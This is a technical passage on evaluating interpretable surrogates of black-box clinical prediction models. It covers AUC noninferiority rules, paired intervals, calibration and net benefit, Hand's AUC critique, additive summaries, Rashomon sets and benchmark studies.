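The hospital's surrogate passes, with T = 0.88 − 0.819 − 0.05 = 0.011. The rule allows a surrogate's AUC to be 0.041 lower than the black box's when the black box scores 0.91, 0.015 lower when it scores 0.65, and only 0.005 lower when it scores 0.55. When the black box performs close to chance, the allowed gap is too small for most test sets to measure reliably.

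Pigot and colleagues applied this rule to their heart-transplant charts. They modelled it on the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on drug trials, under which a new drug may have to keep a stated share of an established drug's benefit over placebo. Here the surrogate is the new drug, the black box is the established drug, and guessing is the placebo. The 90% figure is a judgement, and there is no mathematical proof that losing a tenth of the black box's advantage over guessing is harmless.

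### Intervals for two models tested on the same patients

An AUC measured on test patients is an estimate, and another sample would give a slightly different number. The usual way to calculate its uncertainty is DeLong's method, which uses the fact that an AUC is an average. For each patient who died, we calculate the share of survivors whom the model ranks lower. In the six-patient example, f's shares are 1, 1 and 2/3, and their mean is the AUC of 8/9. The mean is less certain when the shares vary more or there are fewer patients. DeLong's method makes the same calculation for the survivors and adds the two sources of uncertainty.

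Comparing two models needs one more ingredient. If the test set happens to include many patients whose deaths nobody could have foreseen, the black box and its surrogate will both score badly. Their errors of estimation rise and fall together, and much of this shared luck cancels when we subtract one AUC from the other. Write V for the variance of each AUC and C for their covariance, which measures how strongly the two estimates move together. Then

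$$\text{Var}\big(\text{AUC}(g) - \text{AUC}(f)\big) = V_g + V_f - 2C$$

$$\text{Var}(T) = V_g + 0.81\,V_f - 1.8\,C$$

The coefficients in the second line are the square of the rule's 0.90, which is 0.81, and twice its value, which is 1.8. An analyst who treated the two AUCs as independent would set C to zero and get an interval that is too wide.

The covariance term can decide whether a chart passes. One of the transplant charts had an AUC of 0.646, with a 95% interval from 0.626 to 0.666, and its source model's interval was almost the same. Pigot and colleagues reported a T of 0.016, with a paired interval from 0.010 to 0.021. Without the covariance term, the same figures would give an interval from about −0.011 to 0.043, and the chart would have failed. The narrow paired interval implies a correlation of about 0.96 between the two AUC estimates.

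These intervals are computed with both models fixed, so they do not include the variation that would come from retraining the network or regrowing a surrogate tree on slightly different records.

### What a noninferiority test adds

Suppose the hospital tests its models on a few hundred patients and finds an AUC gap of 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.07. The difference is not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. This doesn't show that the surrogate is as good as the network, since a small study can easily miss a large loss. The interval also includes a loss of 0.07, which would be 17% of the network's above-chance AUC.

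In a very large study, by contrast, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. The hospital might find a gap of 0.004, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.006. That gap would be about 1% of what the network achieved beyond chance.

A noninferiority test assumes that the surrogate loses too much accuracy unless the data show otherwise. Before seeing the results, the analysts set the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. The surrogate passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. For the 90% rule, the lower end of the interval for T must be above zero, so the hospital's value of 0.011 would fail if the interval extended 0.015 in each direction. Pigot and colleagues set no margin when they compared their charts with additive models fitted directly to the outcomes. They acknowledge that those comparisons could detect a difference but not establish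 equivalence.

In the six-patient example, g has the same AUC as f but agrees with f on only a third of the patients. On a larger test set with the same pattern, g would therefore pass any noninferiority test on AUC despite this disagreement.

### Calibration and thresholds

A surrogate that returns exactly half the network's probability for every patient keeps the patients in the same order, so its AUC gap is zero and its AUC against the network's decisions is 1. But if doctors use the surrogate to admit anyone with a risk above 20%, they would send home a patient to whom the network gives a 23% risk, because the surrogate gives 11.5%. If the network's probabilities are right, the surrogate is badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities do not match how often patients die.

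Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, examined how APACHE IV, an intensive care risk score, predicted deaths in hospital in a public American data set. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the predicted probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. Flores and colleagues say the sample was too small to generalise from, but it shows that the AUC can be higher for the group whose predicted probabilities are less trustworthy.

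The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so unlike AUC, it depends on calibration. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains how to split it into a refinement loss, which depends only on the ROC curve, and a calibration loss. Halving every probability would change only the calibration loss. Calibration alone is not enough either, because a model that gives every patient the average death rate is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

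An AUC also summarises performance over all thresholds, while a hospital normally uses one. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) points out that two models may have equal AUCs although one is better at the threshold that matters. Hand adds that when two ROC curves cross, the model with the smaller area may be better over almost the whole range of thresholds that anyone would use. Crossing is common. In a comparison of classifiers on ten data sets that Hand cites, only one data set had a classifier that was best at every threshold. He expects crossing most often between similar models, and a surrogate is designed to be similar to its black box.

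If the hospital knows its threshold, it can calculate net benefit, which counts the deaths a model catches and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, the hospital accepts nine false alarms for each death caught, so each false alarm costs one-ninth of a point. Say that among 10,000 patients the network catches 700 deaths with 1,800 false alarms, and the surrogate catches 680 with 1,890:

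$$f: \; \frac{700 - 1800/9}{10000} = 0.050 \qquad\qquad g: \; \frac{680 - 1890/9}{10000} = 0.047$$

The difference of 0.003 is equivalent to failing to predict 30 more deaths with no change in false alarms. A doctor can weigh 30 missed deaths more easily than a gap in AUC.

### Hand's critique and the replies

Hand's main objection concerns the harm done by different errors. The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a dying patient than to raise a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the hospital should flag everyone whose true risk is above 10%. If it is one and a half times as bad, the threshold should be 40%. When nobody knows the ratio, a sensible evaluator would decide how plausible each ratio is and use those weights to average the model's losses.

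Hand showed that an AUC corresponds to such an average, but with weights that depend on the model itself. The AUC puts a lot of weight on the nine-to-one ratio when a model gives many patients risks near 10%, and on a ratio of 1.5 to one when many of the risks are near 40%. But how bad it is to miss a death does not depend on which model the hospital uses. Hand therefore calls the AUC incoherent as a measure of classification, and compares using it to measuring two people's heights with rulers marked in different units.

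He proposed a replacement, the H measure, which uses the same weights for every model. The default weights are highest where both kinds of error are equally serious. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) revised them for unbalanced data, so that errors on the rarer outcome count as more serious.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied in two ways. As the probability of ranking a random positive above a random negative, the AUC involves no costs at all, so the objection does not apply to it. They also rejected Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen patient and that every balance of costs is equally likely. When half the patients die, the expected losses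 under the two assumptions are

$$\text{best thresholds (Hand)}: \; 1 - \text{AUC} \qquad\qquad \text{random thresholds (Flach)}: \; \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{AUC})$$

When thresholds are chosen at random, the weights on misclassification costs no longer depend on the model. Even a perfect ranking then has an expected loss of 1/4, because a random threshold is often bad.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, answered that the problem remains even if costs are left out. A randomly chosen patient's score still comes from the model, so the evaluator would be assuming different risk thresholds for different models. They accepted an exception for screening programmes that can examine only a fixed share of people, whatever their risks, because the threshold should then differ between models. The AUC is coherent in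 that setting, but it treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which they consider seldom if ever appropriate.

The two positions are closer than they look, because using a random patient's score as the threshold amounts to flagging a random share of the patients, which is essentially the screening case. The AUC is a defensible summary when the hospital fills a fixed number of beds. When the hospital instead treats everyone above a fixed risk, Hand's objection stands, and net benefit or the Brier score is a better guide.

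The objection should matter less for a close surrogate than for most comparisons. If g's probabilities are nearly the same as f's, both models imply nearly the same weights. But a tree with eight groups concentrates all its weight on at most eight cost ratios, while the network's weight is spread out.

### Rare outcomes

The AUC does not depend on how common the outcome is, so it can hide the practical size of a loss. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients die. With an AUC of 0.91, a patient who dies ranks by predicted risk, on average, below 9% of the 9,900 survivors, or 891 people. If the AUC falls by 0.03 to 0.88, the average rises to 12%, or 1,188 people, which is 297 more.

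Among 10,000 hospital patients, 100 of whom will die, a threshold that flags 90% of the dying patients and 10% of the survivors produces 90 correct flags and 990 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If half the patients died, nine flags in ten would be correct at the same point on the ROC curve.

When outcomes are rare, researchers often report the area under the precision-recall curve instead. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, and recall is the true positive rate. Flores and colleagues note that this area also ignores calibration, and that critics find little theoretical justification for it. Rare outcomes also make every estimate less certain, because the size of the smaller group, here the 100 deaths, limits how closely an AUC can be estimated.

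### Accuracy against the share of cases handled by rules

All these scores assume that one model handles every case. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, a paper first circulated in 2018, drops that assumption. Wang's hybrid model tries a few simple rules first and sends a case to the black box only if no rule applies. Transparency then has a numerical meaning: it is the share of cases that the rules decide. The training procedure searches for rules that minimise

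$$\text{error rate} + \theta_1 \times \text{number of rules} - \theta_2 \times \text{transparency}$$

Raising θ₂ assigns more cases to the rules. Repeating the search with different settings produces a curve of accuracy against transparency, where transparency is 0% for the pure black box and 100% for a fully readable model. The drop in accuracy between the two ends is the usual loss, and the curve shows how much of it comes from each share of the cases.

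Wang used the juvenile data set, a survey about young people's exposure to violence, to predict delinquency. The curve for this data set stayed almost flat up to about 70% transparency and then fell quickly. Wang also reported the largest share of cases that rules could handle with no loss of accuracy, given as ranges across different black boxes.

| Data set | Black-box accuracy | Share handled by rules at no loss |
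|---|---|---|
| Juvenile delinquency | 90–91% | 61–82% |
| Credit card default | 82% | 89–91% |
| Reoffending | 69–74% | 65–82% |
| Diabetes readmission | 64% | 10–26% |
| Yelp reviews | 76% | 43% |

No model needed more than five rules, but Wang measured accuracy as the percentage of correct answers, which can be a lenient test. About 78% of the clients in the credit card data did not default, so predicting "no default" for everybody would be right almost as often as the black box. In the juvenile data, a single rule decided 78% of the cases by predicting no delinquency. It gave those young people identical scores, so it could not rank them by risk. The ROC-AUC might well have fallen as a result, even though the percentage correct did not.

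The curve can also drop early. Wang built a network to predict which medical fundraising appeals would fail, and it was right 96% of the time. A hybrid model in which rules decided 82% of the cases was right 77% of the time. The rules used only what was known on the day of launch, while the network also had a week of data on donations and views, so part of the loss comes from predicting earlier.

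Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, let the user choose between the rule and the black box for each case. They order the rules from most to least accurate, so a user who wants more transparency goes further down the list and accepts a larger loss. To compare lists without knowing how far users will go, they compute the area under the transparency-accuracy curve:

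$$\text{AUTAC} = \int_0^1 \text{accuracy}(t)\, dt$$

where t is the transparency. In their example about customer credit, rules for 40% of the cases cost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, rules for 70% cost 0.3 and rules for everyone cost 2.8. Joining these points with straight lines gives an average loss of about 0.58 points, four-fifths of which comes from the last 30% of the customers. A single figure for the complete rule list would show only the 2.8.

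With a random forest as the black box, these companion lists had a larger area than the two rival rule lists trained without the black box on seven of eight public data sets, though never by more than 0.011 over the better rival. Pan and colleagues stress that their rules compete with the black box and do not explain it. The curve therefore measures how much accuracy is lost by partly replacing a model, not fidelity. The cases left to the black box stay as opaque as before, and these are often the hard cases, where a doctor may most want reasons.

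Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people to choose between a rule and a black box, given the estimated accuracy of each. About 80% chose the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate in relative terms. At 5%, roughly another fifth of them switched to the black box, but at least 30% preferred the rule even when it was 25% less accurate. Most participants were students of computer science or business, and their answers had no consequences, so the percentages may not apply to doctors. Still, the range of answers suggests that a fixed margin such as 90% would be too strict for some users and too loose for others.

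## Mathematical results on what a simple copy can recover

Some limits on a surrogate's accuracy follow from algebra and hold for any data set. The first is that a fidelity score is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose the black box f and the surrogate g both give yes-or-no predictions. The patients on whom both are right count towards both accuracies, so they cancel when we subtract:

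$$\text{acc}(f) - \text{acc}(g) = P(f \text{ right}, g \text{ wrong}) - P(f \text{ wrong}, g \text{ right})$$

The surrogate and the hospital's network can differ in accuracy only because of patients on whom they disagree. If the network is right for 90% of patients and the surrogate agrees with it on 92%, the surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 82% to 98%. It is 82% if the network is right about all of the other 8%, and 98% if the surrogate is. The fidelity score, which measures only agreement, cannot narrow that range by itself.

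The surrogate's accuracy within this range depends on how often the network is right when the two disagree. In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data, the network was right in about 73% of disagreements. At that rate, the hospital's surrogate would be right for about 86% of patients.

Some disagreements also reduce accuracy more than others. If the network's probabilities are correct, 55% of patients with a predicted risk of 0.55 die, so reversing the network's prediction for them lowers accuracy from 55% to 45%. At a predicted risk of 0.95, reversing it lowers accuracy from 95% to 5%. A surrogate that disagrees with the network on 8% of patients would therefore lose 0.8 percentage points of overall accuracy if those patients all had a risk of 0.55, and 7.2 points if they all had a risk of 0.95.

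The formula also saves work when outcomes are expensive to collect. To compare the two models on 10,000 patients, the hospital needs to find out what happened to only the 800 on whom they disagree. (The same subtraction works for ROC-AUC, apart from ties, if we count pairs of one patient who died and one who survived.)

### The best additive summary of a model

An additive surrogate cannot fully copy a black box that relies on combinations of inputs. Selbæk and Hammer prove which additive surrogate comes closest when the inputs are independent, meaning that knowing the value of one does not help predict the others. An analyst can construct it without a search by computing the black box's partial dependence curve for each input, shifting each curve so that it averages zero, and adding the curves to the black box's average prediction. No other sum of one-input curves has a smaller mean squared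 difference from the black box.

The proof has three steps.

1. A partial dependence curve for age averages f over everyone's other inputs. If age is independent of those inputs, people aged 70 have the same mix of them as everyone else. The curve's value at 70 is then simply f's average prediction for people aged 70.
2. With independent inputs, f splits into a constant, a separate effect for each input, and interaction terms that depend on two or more inputs together. An interaction term averages zero whenever we fix any single input.
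3. An interaction term is therefore uncorrelated with every function of one input, and no one-input curve can predict any of it. The best additive summary keeps the constant and the separate effects, which are the shifted partial dependence curves, and loses the interactions.

A small example shows the size of the loss. Let

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$$

where the inputs are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. To find the partial dependence curve for x₁, we hold x₁ fixed and average over x₂. The second and third terms both average zero, so the curve is x₁. By symmetry the other curve is x₂, and the best additive summary is x₁ + x₂.

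The three terms of f are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so f has variance 3. The summary reproduces 2 of the 3, so the additive share is 2/3. No additive surrogate of this model can have a fidelity above 2/3, or about 0.67, however flexible its curves are. If a surrogate scores 0.66, the shortfall is almost entirely due to its additive form rather than to poor fitting.

### Correlated inputs

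Inputs in medical records are rarely independent. For example, older patients tend to have higher blood pressure and more illnesses, so partial dependence averages the black box's predictions over combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the example have a correlation of 0.8. The partial dependence curves are still x₁ and x₂, because they are calculated without using the correlation. But when the inputs rise and fall together, x₁x₂ is close to x₁², which a one-input curve can represent. The best additive summary adds about 0.49x² to each curve, plus a constant. The variances give the following fidelities.

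| Correlation between the inputs | Summed partial dependence curves | Best additive summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

At a correlation of 0.8, an additive surrogate could leave less than 2% of the black box's variance unexplained, but an analyst relying on partial dependence would conclude that 31% comes from interactions that no additive model can show.

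Selbæk and Hammer found that this problem is common. On their 13 real data sets, they also built additive predictors from explanations other than partial dependence, such as SHAP values. In 48% of comparisons, these predictors matched the black box better than the theorem's supposed maximum. Partial dependence did better than SHAP on all five artificial data sets with independent inputs, but by an average of only 0.005 in R². SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 real data sets, by an average of 0.096.

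They also propose a simple warning sign. The theorem implies that, with independent inputs, multiplying each curve by a fitted weight cannot improve the summary, so an analyst can fit the weights and check whether fidelity improves on new data. In artificial data with independent inputs, refitting changed fidelity by at most 0.4% in relative terms for three of four kinds of black box. For random forests it lowered fidelity by 1.5% to 4.1%, so an analyst has to know what is normal for each kind of model. With a correlation of 0.85 between inputs, refitting improved fidelity by 4% for random forests and by 59% for neural networks.

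Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but have not tested, that neural networks extrapolate wildly to combinations of inputs absent from the data, while tree-based models only return values learned from real cases. Such extrapolation would distort the scale of a network's partial dependence curves, but a fitted weight can correct the scale.

Refitting can fail to reveal the problem, however. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the best weights for the curves x₁ and x₂ are still exactly 1, so refitting changes nothing, although a better additive summary would raise fidelity from 0.69 to 0.98. A large improvement after refitting indicates that the inputs are dependent. If there is no improvement, the partial dependence summary may still not be the best available. Fitting an additive surrogate directly to the black box's predictions is safer.

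### Copying the black box or fitting the outcomes

The readable model that best copies a black box may not be the one that best predicts the outcome. For least squares, which minimizes the mean squared error (MSE), we can calculate the difference exactly.

Write y for the true outcome. The native model t is the best linear fit to y, and the surrogate g is the best linear fit to f. The outcome is the black box's prediction plus its error:

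$$y = f + (y - f)$$

Least-squares fits add up in the same way. The best linear fit to y is the best linear fit to f plus the best linear fit to the error y − f. Call that last fit ℓ. Then t = g + ℓ, and the surrogate's error is

$$y - g = (y - t) + \ell$$

The native model's error, y − t, is uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs, because otherwise t could have been improved. It is therefore uncorrelated with ℓ, so the two mean squares simply add:

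$$\text{MSE}(g) = \text{MSE}(t) + E[\ell^2]$$

The last term is the part of the black box's error that a linear model could predict from the inputs. It cannot be negative, so with unlimited data a linear surrogate never has a smaller mean squared error than the native linear model.

To see this in numbers, let the true outcome be y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with independent inputs again, and let the black box give x₁ slightly too little weight:

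$$f = 0.8x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$$

The black box has a mean squared error of 0.04. The native linear model, x₁ + x₂, has an error of 1, and the surrogate, 0.8x₁ + x₂, has an error of 1.04. The black box predicts far better than the native model, but its surrogate predicts slightly worse than the native model. The surrogate keeps the black box's error in the x₁ coefficient and loses the interaction that made the black box accurate.

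A better black box doesn't remove the limit. If f gave every patient's true risk, its errors would be due only to chance, so ℓ would be zero and the surrogate would be identical to the native model. A hospital can check whether ℓ is zero by fitting a linear model to the network's errors on new patients. If that model can't predict the errors, the surrogate is as accurate as the native model.

The identity holds for any family of models in which the sum of two members, or a multiple of one, also belongs to the family. Additive models qualify. Selbæk and Hammer say of explaining a black box additively and fitting an additive model directly that "they forgo the same information". Both lose the interactions, but the surrogate also takes on any additive pattern in the black box's errors. (In their comparison by ROC-AUC, the directly fitted additive models did score slightly higher than the predictors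 rebuilt from explanations.)

Short decision trees do not qualify, because adding two short trees can produce a longer one. The inequality still holds for them, since with unlimited data the native tree is by definition the best tree of its size. These results are about squared error. A surrogate could still have a higher ROC-AUC than the native model, because least squares doesn't maximise ROC-AUC.

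### Why surrogates can win on real data

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN trees, which copied neural networks, beat trees grown directly from the recorded diagnoses. This doesn't contradict the algebra, because real data sets are finite and the program that grew the directly grown trees does not find the best possible tree.

Learning from a black box can filter out noise. Suppose one branch of a tree contains 20 patients whose true risk of death is 23%. Each record says only that the patient died or survived, so the observed death rate in the branch is typically off by

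$$\sqrt{\frac{0.23 \times 0.77}{20}} \approx 0.094$$

The network has also learned from thousands of other patients, and it gives each of the 20 patients in this branch a probability instead of a yes-or-no outcome. If its average prediction for them is off by 0.05, a tree that copies the network will be closer to the truth than one that uses the records. With 2,000 patients in the branch, the error from using the records falls to about 0.009, while the network's error stays at 0.05 unless someone retrains it. The two errors are equal at about 70 patients.

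A surrogate can also learn from patients with no recorded outcomes, or from invented patients, as TREPAN does, because the network can score both. Both benefits should shrink as recorded outcomes become plentiful. This is consistent with TREPAN's lead being much smaller on the large DNA data set than on the heart-disease records, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

### Eshbaugh's experiments

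Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* compares neural networks with linear surrogates fitted to their predictions and linear models fitted directly to the outcomes. In an artificial test, the outcome was x·sin(x) plus noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network's R² was 0.98, and both linear models scored about −0.01. The curve is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line is flat whether it is fitted to the outcomes or to an accurate network's predictions.

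The identity also shows why the medical insurance result looks suspicious. The surrogate left 0.33 of the variance in charges unexplained, the native linear model 0.22 and the network 0.13. The surrogate's extra 0.11 over the native linear model would have to be a linear pattern in the network's errors, leaving only 0.02 of the network's 0.13 that no linear model could predict.

The fidelity score makes the figures even harder to reconcile. The native model's error consists of the part of the network's output that the surrogate misses and the part of the network's error that no linear model can predict. The typical size of an error is the square root of its variance, which is √0.22, or about 0.47, for the native model and √0.02, or about 0.14, for the unpredictable part of the network's error. The surrogate's typical mismatch with the network must be at least the difference between these,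 about 0.33, which is a variance of about 0.107.

But a fidelity of 0.92 means the mismatch is only 8% of the variance in the network's predictions. That variance would therefore have to be at least 0.107 / 0.08, or about 1.3 times the variance of the charges. A well-fitted network's predictions vary less than the outcomes, and here we would expect a ratio of about 0.87. Rounding in the published scores could bring the required ratio down to about 1.0, but not to 0.87.

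The identity is exact only if the analyst fits and scores all the models on the same population. If the analyst fits them on some records and scores them on others, chance differences between the two groups affect every score. The most likely explanation is therefore some combination of a poorly fitted network and a small or different test sample.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of the income distribution, and tested it on areas with lower and higher incomes. Errors here are root mean squared errors.

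| Test areas | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was almost the same in the middle and highest groups, yet the surrogate was much worse than the network in one and better in the other. In the lowest group fidelity fell by more than half, but the surrogate lost less accuracy relative to the network than it did in the middle group. (R² divides the mismatch by the variance of the network's predictions, so fidelity can also fall just because those predictions vary less within a group.)

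The network's training data included no high-income areas, and it apparently extrapolated to them worse than a linear model did. The same could happen at a hospital that starts admitting a different kind of patient. The surrogate would match the network as well as before, so the fidelity score would not show that the network's predictions had become unreliable.

### Why accurate simple models may exist

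When data are plentiful, a surrogate cannot beat the best native model of the same kind, so it matters whether an accurate native model is likely to exist. Rudin argues that one often does, and her argument relies on the Rashomon set, the collection of models that predict almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001 after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

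*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) formalizes the argument as theorems. It defines the Rashomon set as every model in a family whose training error exceeds the best model's by no more than a chosen tolerance, such as one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the family that belongs to this set.

One theorem concerns a family of complex models that contains a smaller family of simple ones. It assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ of it, and that the loss is smooth, so a small change to a model can raise its loss only slightly. If non-overlapping balls of radius δ are packed into the Rashomon set, each ball contains a simple model, so there are at least as many accurate simple models as balls. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) uses this argument to explain why a larger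 Rashomon set contains more simple models.

The argument depends mainly, however, on the assumption that a simple model is always nearby. If the best complex model has a simple neighbour and the loss is smooth, that neighbour is nearly as accurate even if the Rashomon set is tiny. A large set adds more simple models to choose from. A black box that relies heavily on interactions may have no additive model nearby, as with f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and independent inputs.

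Semenova and colleagues also prove a result that does not need this assumption. They suppose instead that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are in the Rashomon set, a sample of 526 has at least a 99% chance of containing a simple model about as good as the best complex one. If only 0.1% are in the set, the sample has to contain 5,156 models. The size of the set matters here, but Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial, since nobody picks readable models at random. They also concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

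Their experiments support the general idea. On all 52 public data sets they tried, they moved from simple to complex families, such as deeper and deeper trees. The best model's training error fell at first, but after a certain point it hardly changed while the Rashomon ratio shrank, so the extra complexity added mostly bad models.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon sets are often large because outcomes are partly random. Whether a patient dies within a year, for example, depends partly on events that no record contains, so even the best model makes many mistakes. This randomness makes results on the training data a less reliable guide to results on new data. When analysts notice the difference in testing, they choose a simpler family of models. In simpler families, a larger share of the models is close to the best. The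 researchers prove this for decision trees under certain assumptions and observe it on 19 data sets.

Noise also brings models closer together in a more direct way. Take two models with error rates of 10% and 15%, and suppose that random events reverse 20% of the outcomes. The error rates become

$$0.10 \times 0.8 + 0.90 \times 0.2 = 0.26 \qquad\qquad 0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times 0.2 = 0.29$$

The gap falls from five percentage points to three, so more models fit within any fixed tolerance.

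The argument is much weaker when the inputs determine the answer, as when the task is to tell whether a photograph contains a chair. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts that complex neural networks dominate such problems, including computer vision and language. Rudin limits the case for simple models to noisy problems in which the simple family can approximate the complex one well, and says that this covers most noisy tabular data.

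Breiman believed that accuracy usually requires complexity. Rudin replies that Breiman was thinking of linear models and of trees grown by CART, his 1984 program, which splits the data one step at a time and never searches for the best tree overall. A linear model has to raise or lower the risk of reoffending by the same amount for each year of age, while an additive model can let the risk fall and then level off. Modern programs can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes. Rudin's criticism is fair, and it applies equally to studies in which a surrogate beats an old tree-growing program.

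An analyst can roughly judge whether to look for a simple model by training several kinds of model, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends this check, which comes from Semenova and colleagues' 2019 work. The check takes little effort, but it indicates only that a search is worthwhile.

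The simple model may still be a poor copy of the hospital's network. Semenova and colleagues found that as outcomes become noisier, the models in the Rashomon set tend to disagree more about individual cases. So although noise makes an accurate replacement easier to find, it can also make that replacement less faithful to the original model.

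## Benchmarks across many data sets

Algebra alone cannot show how much accuracy readable models lose on real data, so researchers have to measure it.

### Ninety data sets and models with seven parts

A 2022 benchmark compared black boxes, native interpretable models and surrogates on the same 90 data sets, each with two possible outcomes. The data sets came from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of real and simulated data. The researchers used 75% of the records in each data set for training and 25% for testing.

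The black boxes were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines. The readable models were decision trees, logistic regressions and rule lists, each limited to seven parts (nodes, coefficients or rules). The limit comes from psychological research on how many items people can hold in short-term memory. The researchers also trained these three types without a size limit and counted any with more than 50 parts as black boxes.

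The researchers built surrogates of the best black box from the same three types of small model, along with TREPAN trees and RuleFit, which builds a linear model from rules found in a random forest.

The benchmark defines three differences between the scores of the best black box (f), the best native model (t) and the best surrogate (g).

| Name in the benchmark | Difference | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
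| Cost of comprehensibility | f − t | Accuracy lost by fitting a readable model directly |
| Cost of explainability | f − g | Accuracy lost by copying the black box (the counterpart of the AUC gap) |
| Benefit of explaining | g − t | Accuracy gained by going through a black box |

The third difference is the first minus the second.

The best black box had a higher F1 score than the best native model on 62 of the 90 data sets (69%). Most of the differences were small, but a few were large, some favoring the black box and others the native model. Surrogates scored slightly higher than native models on average (p = 0.003). This gain was statistically significant on the 62 data sets where the black box had beaten the native model (p < 0.001) but not on the other 28 (p = 0.20).

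That pattern makes sense if the black box filters out noise, because it can only pass on an advantage that it has. But the way the researchers selected models could also explain some of it. They chose the best model of each kind by its score on the test data, which favoured the surrogates because there were five types of surrogate and only three types of native model. If all the candidates were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best of five would beat the best of three by about 0.32 standard deviations on average. With 100 test cases and 80% accuracy, that is 1.3 percentage points. The actual advantage from having more candidates must be smaller, since the candidates shared the same test cases, but the surrogates' lead was also small.

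Sorting the data sets by test score adds another bias. A native model that scores low on the test cases by chance is more likely to lose to the black box, so its data set is more likely to be among the 62, where the surrogate looks good by comparison. Native models that score high by chance tend to be among the 28. The p-value of 0.003 is based on all 90 data sets, so it avoids this second bias but not the first.

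The benchmark also tested which properties of the data predict the cost of comprehensibility. It was larger when a straight boundary separated the two classes poorly, and smaller when more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. The second finding fits the argument by Semenova and colleagues that noise brings simple and complex models closer together. But with only 90 data sets and many candidate properties, a few properties would look significant by chance.

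The researchers scored the models by F1 and accuracy, so their results do not translate directly into ROC-AUC. The loss in performance from using interpretable models might have been larger in ROC-AUC, because small trees assign the same score to many patients. The researchers also left out boosted trees and additive models, which are stronger examples of black-box and interpretable models, respectively.

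### Predictors rebuilt from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer measured ROC-AUC for predictors that they assembled from explanations instead of fitting. They used eight classification data sets of 270 to 5,404 records each. Three are medical (breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease), two concern wine quality, and the others cover speech sounds, spam and the biodegradability of chemicals. On each data set they trained a random forest, a gradient-boosted model, a neural network and a support vector machine, and they repeated this for 20 random splits into training and test data, for a total of 640 black boxes.

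They explained every black box with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE). ALE divides an input's range into narrow intervals and measures how much the prediction changes across each one, using only the records inside it. It then adds up the changes to form a curve. Unlike partial dependence, ALE avoids unrealistic combinations of inputs.

Each method produces one curve per input, and Selbæk and Hammer add up the curves to make predictions. They fit only the overall level, so a good score has to come from the explanation. For comparison, they also fit an additive model and a linear model directly to the outcomes. The last column of the table gives each predictor's retained discrimination.

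| Predictor | ROC-AUC | Gap to black box | Retained discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 | – | 100% |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 | 0.017 | 96% |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.022 | 95% |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 0.027 | 94% |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 | 0.034 | 92% |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 | 0.047 | 89% |
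| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.072 | 83% |

The linear model was trained without the black box, yet its above-chance ROC-AUC is 92% of the black box's. It would pass a 90% rule like the one for the heart-transplant charts, ignoring the margin for statistical error. On data like these, a surrogate can therefore pass the rule without capturing any of the black box's advantage over a linear model.

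The linear model is a more demanding baseline than chance. The black box beats it by 0.034 and the SHAP predictor by 0.012, about a third of the black box's advantage. The partial dependence predictor keeps about a fifth of that advantage, and the ALE and LIME predictors do worse than the linear model.

LIME's local models shrink their weights towards zero, and Selbæk and Hammer conclude that its curves contain useful information but on the wrong scale. When they gave each curve a fitted weight, LIME's average fidelity (R²) over all 13 of their real data sets rose from 0.54 to 0.76. But shrinking every curve by the same factor would not affect ROC-AUC, so to score as low as it did, LIME must have shrunk some inputs' curves more than others or given some curves the wrong shape.

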